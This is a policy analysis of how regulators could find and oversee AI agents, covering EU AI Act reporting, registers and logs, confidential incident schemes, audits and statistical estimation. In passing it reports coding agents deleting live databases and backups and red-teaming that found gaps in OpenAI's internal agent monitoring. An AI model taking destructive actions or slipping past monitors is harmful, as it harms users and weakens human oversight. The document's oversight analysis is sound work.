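The EU amended its AI Act just before the reporting duty in Article 73 was due to start on August 2, 2026. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 73's start date unchanged but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August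 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 formally applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that identify those systems don't apply yet. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. A regulator that received no reports in 2026 could not conclude that high-risk agents had caused no serious harm.

Some systems may never come under the duty. The transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* cover high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. A private employer's hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules if its maker made no significant design changes. It might be hard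 to decide when small updates add up to a significant change.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the company must usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

Under a separate EU rule that already applies, makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

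### Missing, false and duplicate reports

Reporting rules don't help if nobody knows an agent was involved, as with the potter's cancelled order. The AI's role can be unclear even in events with published sources, and Kumar and colleagues marked it as debatable in 113 records.

Firms that know about an incident may not report it because the report could help a customer sue them or attract a regulator's attention. Assuring them that a report is not an admission removes only part of that risk, since the facts in it could still be damaging. A firm can also settle privately with the victim, which keeps the agent out of public databases but doesn't make it safer.

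Companies that disclose their flaws look worse in incident reports than companies that hide them. Products that security researchers like to test also look worse, because each successful attack can become a record, while evidence that a safeguard worked is seldom published. If companies were ranked by number of records, those that disclose flaws would rank worse than a company whose products nobody had examined.

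False reports are difficult to exclude. A quotation in the registry proves only that a source made a claim. Automated collection adds other mistakes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. One entry, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is about an industry survey, and according to the entry's own explanation, the article reports no specific AI incident. Anyone who counted entries without reading them would count it as an incident. The monitor also files OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) under real estate, apparently because the summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform". A study of agents by industry that relied on the monitor's categories would assign this failure to the wrong industry.

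A genuine report may also fail to reach everyone who needs it, because several products can share a fault but people often tell only one company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a system for sending one report to all the organisations affected. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

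### Confidential reporting, and its cost to the public

One way to get more candid reports is to let people make them in confidence. NASA runs a voluntary system that does this for aviation safety problems, and analysts look for patterns across the reports. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme that companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia published for comment in August 2026. The paper argues that firms currently investigate AI security incidents internally, so the lessons rarely reach anyone else.

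Members would report cases in which an AI system entered another organisation's computers without authorisation or exposed confidential information, as well as some near misses. Under the timetable described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and explain within 90 days what they had fixed. They would have to report even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

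The scheme would also require members to preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The preserved records would fill many gaps in the Replit case, where outsiders can't tell exactly what access the agent had. But a central collection of customers' prompts and credentials would attract thieves and need strict access rules.

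SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report, so confidentiality may not be enough to make them candid. A firm that fears a lawsuit may not join. Axios quotes an Nvidia security executive who says there has been very little pushback, but companies may feel differently once they have a costly failure to report.

The secrecy would hurt the public. A retailer choosing a purchasing agent could not find out which products had failed, and victims might never learn that others had suffered the same harm. Journalists and researchers couldn't check whether SAFE had drawn the right lessons, and government agencies would take part only as observers, with no control. California's law has some of the same drawbacks, because it exempts incident reports from the state's public records act and requires the yearly summaries to protect trade secrets.

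A reasonable compromise would be to keep the raw evidence confidential but publish a short account of each incident, covering the setting, the kind of tools, the level of human approval and the harm. Leaving out the company's name would protect it only partly, because customers and journalists may recognise an unusual case. Confidentiality also wouldn't provide the missing total needed to calculate an incident rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's own reports can't be used to estimate how often aviation problems occur.

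### Evidence of use, and leads for inspectors

A single well-sourced incident report is enough to prove that someone was using an agent with certain powers in a particular setting. The Replit case shows that by July 2025 at least one company had a coding agent that could delete its live data. A lack of reports doesn't prove that a sector has no agents, because its agents may be safe or its firms may not disclose incidents.

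Inspectors can also use reports to decide what to look for. Replit began separating its databases after July 2025, but an agent in another company's product deleted PocketOS's data nine months later. A regulator that read both accounts could ask every major coding platform whether its agents can reach live databases, whether the same access key can delete the backups, and whether a person must approve deletions. It could also put these questions to a sample of firms that have never reported an incident, and count the agents it finds.

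## Registers, logs and audits required by law

A company can refuse to answer an inspector's questions about its agents unless a law obliges it to answer. The EU AI Act requires companies to register systems it classes as high-risk, keep automatic logs for them and show those logs to the authorities. Most of these duties have not taken effect yet, and they will not cover most agents that buy stock, write code or browse the web.

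### What the EU register will contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider (in EU law, usually the company that puts an AI system on the market) must register itself and any high-risk system in an EU database before selling the system or starting to use it. The duty covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, public bodies must also register their use of these systems, but private companies that only use them do not have to.

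The public won't see every entry. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each party must submit:

| Who registers | Main contents of the entry |
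|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, whether it is still on the market, the EU countries where it is available, its conformity documents and its instructions for use |
| Provider that considers its system exempt | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, the legal condition for the exemption, and whether it is still on the market |
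| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection |

The register has no field for how many customers a system has, how many copies are running or how often they run. Suppose one company sells a hiring agent to 5,000 employers, and ten other companies each sell their own agent to 20 employers. The register would have one entry for the first agent and ten for the others, although the first has 25 times as many customers as the other ten combined. The instructions for use should explain how a person can oversee the agent, but they can't show whether any of the 5,000 employers follow them.

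The register is therefore more like a list of car models than California's records of driverless cars, which cover individual vehicles and the miles they drive. It is most useful for tracking use in the public sector, because each public body has to register its own. If 40 city councils registered the same benefits system, a researcher would know that at least 40 councils were using it, but not how many claims it handled.

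The kettle agent wouldn't appear in the register, because buying stock is not on the high-risk list. Ordinary programming isn't on the list either, so the coding agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and a Replit customer would also be absent. The register leaves out most AI systems and most of the companies using them, so the European Commission's trial website, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, considerably overstates its coverage by describing it as "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

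A general-purpose agent can become high-risk if a customer gives it a sensitive job. If the retailer told its AI office assistant to rank job applicants, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act, with a duty to register it. A small business might never realise that changing an agent's instructions had this effect.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

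The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the logging requirement and the other main duties for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The start date for registration is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 still applies to provisions without their own dates. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) notes that companies might therefore already have to register. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the Commission won't set up the database until the second half of that year (Henning, 2026), so regulators can't yet use it to find anything.

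The Omnibus also simplified the entries that providers must still file for systems they consider exempt, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission had wanted to drop these entries altogether. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports.

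They deleted two items from the earlier list, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of EU countries where the system is available. The new entry will still show which exemption the provider relies on, such as the one for preparatory tasks, but national officials won't be able to tell from the entry whether the system is available in their country.

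### Who must keep logs, and who can see them

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the events to record, so two AI agents used for hiring could produce logs that are hard to compare. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must cover at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

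Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months could be too short for a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only after several rounds of recruitment. Because the duty covers only logs under their control, if the provider of a self-hosted agent never receives its logs, only the deployer has to keep them.

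National authorities can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can ask the national authority for information, which the authority must request from the company if necessary. The public has no general right to see the logs. If a hiring agent rejects an applicant, the applicant might be entitled to an explanation of the decision, but not to the agent's full record.

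### How much detail a log should contain

Chan and colleagues describe activity logs that range from brief summaries to a complete record, but they don't divide that range into fixed levels. The table below divides it into four steps and applies each to the kettle agent.

| What the log contains | Example | What a regulator could learn | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries or samples | 31 orders in March, one cancelled | Roughly how much the agent does | Low, though small totals can reveal one firm's business |
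| Only significant actions | Every payment above £5,000, with the date and supplier | When the agent spent large sums, and whether someone approved them | Reveals suppliers and prices |
| Every tool call and its result | Each page opened and email sent | How a mistake happened | Reveals the names and messages of staff and outsiders, such as the potter |
| Everything | Also the agent's instructions, memory and written reasoning | Possibly why it cancelled the potter's order | Can expose passwords, trade secrets and private conversations |

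More detailed logs also cost more to store and take more expertise to analyse. Chan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a full record from agents in high-risk settings. For an agent that buys kettles, a log of significant actions would usually be enough, although with only that log an investigator might miss a fault that caused hundreds of small errors.

Chan and colleagues would limit both the detail a regulator receives from a log and how much of the log it can access. The regulator could receive totals, records without names, or records that identify people. Its access could cover every record, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records for which it had shown a compelling need. For example, a statistics office would need only totals, while an official investigating the potter's complaint would need one day's identifiable records.

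Financial regulation offers a precedent for collecting identities only above a threshold. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, collects identifying information about large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Under a similar rule, regulators could see when one company's agents make large payments through several providers, which no single provider's log would show. Small users would not have to identify themselves, but companies might split their activity to stay below the threshold.

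### Agents inside AI companies

The agents that AI companies use for their own work leave few traces outside the company. For example, the public knows how heavily OpenAI's staff use Codex only because OpenAI published the figures.

The EU AI Act covers some internal use. A company's first use of its own system in the EU is one of the events that trigger the rules, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An AI company that built an agent to screen applicants for its Paris office would have to register it. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it usually would not cover research agents running in California.

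California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company handles such risks from its internal use of the models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

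These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to report how many agents they run internally, what those agents can access, or what share of their actions a person reviews. Because it covers only catastrophic risks, a company could comply without telling the state about thousands of agents that it considered harmless.

Outside auditors could ask for those details. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum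 standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The value of these audits will depend on what companies let the auditors see. An auditor who read only a company's policies would learn little about how many agents it runs. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check its records of computing use and access keys for activity that its list of internal agents doesn't explain. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. An auditor who relied on a company's monitoring records without testing them could miss the same activity the company had missed.

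### Targeted requests from regulators

A regulator can often learn more by asking a few companies precise questions than by registering everyone. Britain's financial regulators can already require the firms they supervise to provide specified information, under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Their survey on AI was voluntary, but they could use this power to make selected banks report how many payments agents made last month, the largest payment allowed without approval, and how many payments staff reversed. AISI's monitor of public tools could help them choose which kinds of payment to ask about.

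The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office similar powers over companies that make both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and some financial services. These powers would cover many agents that model providers sell under their own names. If the retailer built its own agent on another company's model, a national authority would be responsible instead.

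The AI Office can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may ignore, though any answer it gives must be correct. The Office can also issue a binding decision, and if a company refuses to comply, fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can order a company to preserve data, explain its system and give access to it, and its officials can inspect business premises in the EU and copy records. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information, and it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, so a general census of office agents might go beyond what it can demand.

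Another way to find out who is behind large deployments is to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do before opening an account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

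A narrower US rule, an export control, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule gives data-centre operators a reason to find out who their customers are, but it doesn't require anyone to count agents.

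A complete list of cloud customers would show who rented machines but not what they ran on them. A regulator could use the list to contact the largest customers and ask about their agents, but it wouldn't help the regulator find an agent on a retailer's own server or on a small rented machine.

### How companies could avoid or weaken the rules

A provider can decide for itself that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk and, for example, performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The maker of a hiring agent might say that the agent only sorts documents before a manager decides. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, so an agent that scored each applicant's abilities would probably remain high-risk. Under the new registration rules, authorities that want to see a provider's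 reasoning will have to request it case by case.

Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and those whose systems produce output for use there. But the rules are much harder to enforce against a company with no office, staff or assets in Europe. The AI Office can enter premises only inside the EU, and it may learn of a foreign company that never registers only after someone complains.

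A company can also comply while revealing very little. "Helps staff with recruitment" might accurately describe a system's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the agent schedules interviews or rejects applicants. The Commission could make entries more useful by requiring providers to choose from a list of actions, such as ranking applicants, sending rejections or making payments, and to state which need a person's approval. The entry would still describe only the product as supplied, and a deployer could turn the approvals off.

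The delay also gives companies more time to use the exemption for systems already on the market. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports warnings that companies will rush their riskiest systems to market first, since those carry the most obligations. If they do, the register's largest gaps will be among the systems regulators most need to know about.

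Stricter logging would bring risks, particularly if a government collected everyone's logs in one place. Thieves who broke in could find passwords, customers' addresses and the prices that rival firms pay. Officials might also want to search the logs for tax evasion or illegal working, or to find out who had contacted a particular journalist. The European Union allows the AI Office to use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but that rule wouldn't prevent theft.

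It would be safer to leave the logs with the companies and let regulators request particular records. To discourage companies from altering the logs, a regulator could require each company to submit a nightly hash, a short code calculated from that day's log. The code wouldn't reveal the log's contents. If the retailer later deleted the potter's cancelled order, the log would no longer match the code. But a hash can't show that the retailer recorded every order, so an inspector would still need to compare the log with the retailer's bank statements and its suppliers' invoices.

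## How far the sources agree

Published figures about agents are hard to compare because two studies can each report a share for "software" or "the United States" while covering different people and months and counting different units.

### How much agent activity is software work

*How are AI agents used?* sorts the results of several studies into one set of occupational groups. The table gives the share for computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers, IT support staff and data scientists.

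| Source | Software share | Unit | Period | Agents only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | 30.4% | Agent queries | July–October 2025 | Yes |
| Claude API | 51.7% | API use | November 2025 | No |
| OpenRouter | 58% | Tokens | May–November 2025 | No |
| Public tools | 65.8% | Tools published | November 2024–February 2026 | Yes |
| Public tools | 92% | Tool downloads | November 2024–February 2026 | Yes |

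The two figures for public tools use the same collection and categories but differ by 26 percentage points. Counting downloads gives more weight to popular packages and to servers with many tools. On Smithery, which counts uses instead, the share was 72%. Stein's headline figures of 67% of tools and 90% of downloads differ slightly from those in the table because they use different task categories and count downloads by server.

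OpenRouter's figure also depends heavily on whether it counts tokens or requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If the same ratio held for whole requests, 58% of tokens would come from only 26% to 32% of requests.

The measured software share also depends on the date and the choice of categories. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by late November. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a larger set of OpenRouter data. In the final week of that data, programming made up 37% of categorised tokens and "technology" another 26%, so a researcher could report a software share of 37% or 63% that week, depending on whether they counted "technology" as software.

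Comet's figure is low partly because it covers consumer accounts in a browser, while programmers mostly use agents in coding tools. Queries also appear to be sorted by the user's occupation, in which case a programmer's request to book a flight would count as software work.

The Claude API and OpenRouter figures mix agents with other uses of AI models, such as summarising a document. Role-play alone made up 17% of OpenRouter's tokens in Stein's comparison. Anthropic's study of tool calls leaves out these other uses. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls, close to its 51.7% share of all API use. But both figures describe one company's customers, and counting calls gives extra weight to coding agents.

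Four of the five shares are above half, and all five are far above the 1.8% of the world's workers who have computing jobs. This is good evidence that software is a major use of agents, but it doesn't support a single percentage, even an average of the five. API customers, router customers and people who publish tools are disproportionately developers, so these sources could all overstate software's share.

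### How much of it is American

In Stein's comparison, the United States accounts for 26% of Claude.ai use, 47.2% of OpenRouter's tokens and 49.7% of tool downloads from PyPI. The comparison has no US percentage for Comet or the Claude API. Cloudflare traced 40% of bot traffic to the United States, but most of those bots were not agents.

The OpenRouter and PyPI figures are close, but this doesn't confirm that half of agent activity is American. OpenRouter's figure is based on where the account holder pays, and PyPI's on where the downloading machine is. If the Leeds retailer had an American parent company that paid its bills and rented a machine in Virginia, both sources would wrongly count the kettle agent as American, each for a different reason.

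Claude.ai's lower share mainly reflects people using a chat service. The service isn't available in China, which raises the share of every country where it is available. The OpenRouter figure would also differ if it measured spending instead of tokens, and it could change quickly. Asia's share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 13% to 31% in roughly a year.

The three sources agree more closely on Europe, whose share ranges from 18.4% to 21.3%. They disagree on China, which has 6% of OpenRouter's tokens and 11% of the downloads.

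### Why the autonomy figures don't convert

Anthropic detected a human in the loop in 73% of API tool calls. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. These figures are a share of calls, a share of systems and a length of time, so they can't be converted into one another.

A researcher can't convert a share of calls into a share of runs without knowing how many calls each run contains. Suppose a provider records 1,000 calls, of which 730 involve a person. If 73 supervised runs made ten calls each and one unsupervised run made 270, then 99% of the runs were supervised. If one supervised run made all 730 calls and 27 unsupervised runs made ten each, then only 4% of the runs were supervised. Anthropic can't tell which case is closer to the truth for its API because it can't link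 the calls into sessions.

Steps can't be converted into minutes either. The kettle agent might make 30 calls in 45 seconds, and its builder could report those calls as three steps or 30. If a timer rather than a buyer started the agent, it could take the same number of steps and seconds with nobody watching.

Converting one measure into another would require records of the same runs that show every call, its time and every human decision. Anthropic could calculate all three measures for Claude Code, where it can link the requests. But the relationship it found for programmers might not hold for an insurer's agent or an API customer's.

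### Estimating what two lists both miss

Sources that cover different agents can still help estimate how many there are in total. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one method finds 400 agents, another finds 300, and 60 agents are on both lists. The second method found 60 of the first method's 400, or 15%. If it also finds 15% of all agents, then its 300 are 15% of 2,000:

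total = first list × second list / overlap = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists contain 640 different agents between them, so about 1,360 are on neither.

Human-rights researchers use more elaborate versions of this method. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes the group's 2002 study of the war in Kosovo. From 4,400 documented deaths, the group estimated that about 10,400 Kosovar Albanian civilians had died between March and June 1999. In 2011, after more than a decade of collecting records, another organization documented about 14,000 deaths and disappearances in 1998 and 1999, most of them in those four months. The later count includes some military personnel, so the match is approximate.

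The simple formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. It fails if both methods tend to miss the same agents. Suppose 4,000 agents are running, 2,000 of them on private machines that neither method can reach. The first method finds 20% of the other 2,000 and the second finds 15%, independently of each other. The lists again contain 400 and 300 agents, with 60 in common, so the formula again gives 2,000, half the true number.

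The estimate is too high when the methods cover different kinds of agent, because few agents appear on both lists. A provider's log covers agents that use its model, while a scan for open-weight models would mostly find agents that don't. If only six agents appeared on both lists, the formula would give 20,000, however many agents were running.

Stein's data on coding agents illustrate a further problem. Traces in the code history revealed AI help in 55 of 197 repositories. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged the README pages of 85, and 24 repositories were on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates that 195 of the 197 repositories had AI help. That could be right, but 24 is also the overlap expected by chance if the two methods measured unrelated things. This is quite plausible, since one method looks for help with code and the other for AI-written documentation.

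HRDAG explains that with three or more lists, researchers can model how some of them depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of methods for counting disease cases, also recommends using at least three sources. But agents that hide from every list are still a problem.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested this approach on actions missing from agents' logs. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro interrupted the software that delivered two of the logs. A third source recorded the changes that remained at the end, such as edited records and sent messages. With all three sources, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, it did so in ten, and the estimates averaged about 54 actions too low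 in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what both had missed.

Theodoro used one test setup and excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate with three sources falls from 97% to 90%. A regulator would also have a harder job, because it would be counting agents across many companies instead of actions in one system.

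A bad estimate can look almost as precise as a good one. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third source couldn't detect. The estimated range became only slightly wider, but it contained the true number in 19% of tests instead of about 95%. A regulator therefore has to examine how each source collects its data before trusting the total.

### The identifiers that matching needs

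The method also requires someone to recognise the same agent on both lists. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that matched lists of deaths in Yemen by name, explains that missed matches make the estimate too high and false matches make it too low. In the example with 60 shared agents, a regulator that recognised only 30 would estimate a total of 4,000 agents. If it recognised all 60 but wrongly matched 40 more, it would estimate 1,200.

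Theodoro compared matching actions by exact identifier with matching them by what they did. The second, looser method reduced the share of ranges that contained the true number from 95% to 89% in a simulated back office, and from 95% to 40% in a simulated IT department. When 5% of the lines in all three logs were forged, no range contained the true number.

Privacy rules often remove the identifiers needed for matching. The category counts that Anthropic gave to outside researchers contain no account names, and a network's monthly traffic totals don't show which operator made each request. The random noise in differentially private counts can also distort the estimate when the overlap is small. If a true overlap of six gives an estimate of 20,000, a noisy count of eight would lower it to 15,000 and a count of four would raise it to 30,000.

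A statistics office could match the original records in confidence and publish only the size of each list and the overlap. It could match them by company registration number, which many providers and banks probably hold for their business customers. This would count companies with agents rather than the agents themselves. The office would also hold a record of which companies use which providers, and that record would be valuable to a rival or a thief.

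### What each source can contribute

The ratings in this table are for a regulator trying to learn where agents run and how closely people supervise them.

| Source | What it records | Main blind spot | Location | Autonomy | Privacy cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Accounts, requests and tool calls | Other companies' models and privately run ones | Fair: customer's country | Fair: best in the provider's own products | High | Claim in the instructions that a person reviews the work |
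| Outside access to provider data | Categories of use and their sizes | Rare uses and business customers | Fair, if the provider releases it | Fair: depends on the questions | Low to medium | Plant conversations |
| Public tool registries | Published tools and downloads | Private and remote tools | Fair: downloading machine | Poor: shows powers, not supervision | Low | Download a package repeatedly |
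| Internet scans | Control pages and servers open to the internet | Agents behind firewalls | Fair: machine's address | Poor | Low, but high if researchers call the tools | Change the page title |
| Code repositories | Agents' files and signatures in public code | Private code and unlabelled work | Poor | Poor to fair: approval rules in code | Medium: contains names | Switch off the label |
| Web traffic counts | Requests to a network's customers | Agents that look like people | Fair: origin of the request | Poor | High inside the company, low for totals | Use a browser's name |
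| Model routers | Tokens and tool calls | Direct use of providers and privately run models | Fair: billing country | Poor | High inside the company, low for totals | Declare a false program name |
| Fingerprints | Patterns in connections, browsers and behaviour | New or well-disguised agents | Poor to fair: visitor's address | Poor | High: monitors people too | Imitate a person |
| Signed requests | The signer's web address | Agents that don't sign | Fair: if the signer's country is known | Poor | Low for companies, high for individuals | Leave out the signature |
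| Surveys | Firms' and developers' answers | Agents the respondent doesn't know about | Good: firm's country and industry | Good, if the questions are specific | Low to medium | Give a false answer |
| Incident reports | Publicly disclosed failures and flaws | Agents that cause no reported problem | Poor to fair | Good for single cases | Medium | Settle privately |
| Legal registers and logs | Registered products, and detailed logs on request | Uses outside the high-risk rules | Fair: countries of sale | Good with logs, poor from the register alone | Low for the register, high for logs | Declare the system exempt |

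### Good pairs and shared blind spots

Provider logs and code repositories complement each other as evidence about coding agents. Claude Code's logs include work on private projects, while public repositories also contain traces of rival agents. Anthropic uses both in its study of expertise. The share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. If sessions doubled while labelled commits stayed level, researchers could check whether users had switched off the labels or moved to private projects.

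A survey can correct a misleading impression from code data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey, which put Claude Code at 66% and GitHub Copilot at 59%. In Stein's data, Claude accounted for 69% of AI-assisted MCP servers and Copilot for only 9%. Stein assigned each server to a single agent, but a developer may use several, so Copilot's low share doesn't show that few developers use it.

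The best pair of sources for checking an agent's autonomy is the provider's log and the deployer's own records. The provider can confirm that the kettle agent made 30 calls, and the retailer can show whether a buyer approved the order. A company could also check its survey answers by searching its staff's computers for agents, but that search would miss agents that run elsewhere, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent.

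Signed requests can help test fingerprint detectors because the signatures identify some agents with certainty. A website could hide the signatures from its detector and count how many of those agents the detector still recognised. The result would probably overstate how well the detector recognises agents in general, since operators that sign have little reason to disguise their agents.

Incident reports can expose gaps in the other sources, for example when a failure involves a high-risk product that its maker never registered. They would be a poor choice for the two-list formula, because Kumar and colleagues record events rather than agents.

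Some sources miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence. Provider logs, outside studies of those logs and model routers all miss models that people run on their own machines. Tool registries and code repositories both miss private software, and scans also miss it when it is behind a firewall. Traffic counts and signed requests both miss agents that pose as people.

None of these sources would show an agent that runs on an open-weight model in the retailer's back office, uses private tools and only rearranges the retailer's own files. A survey, an inspection or an incident report could still reveal it.
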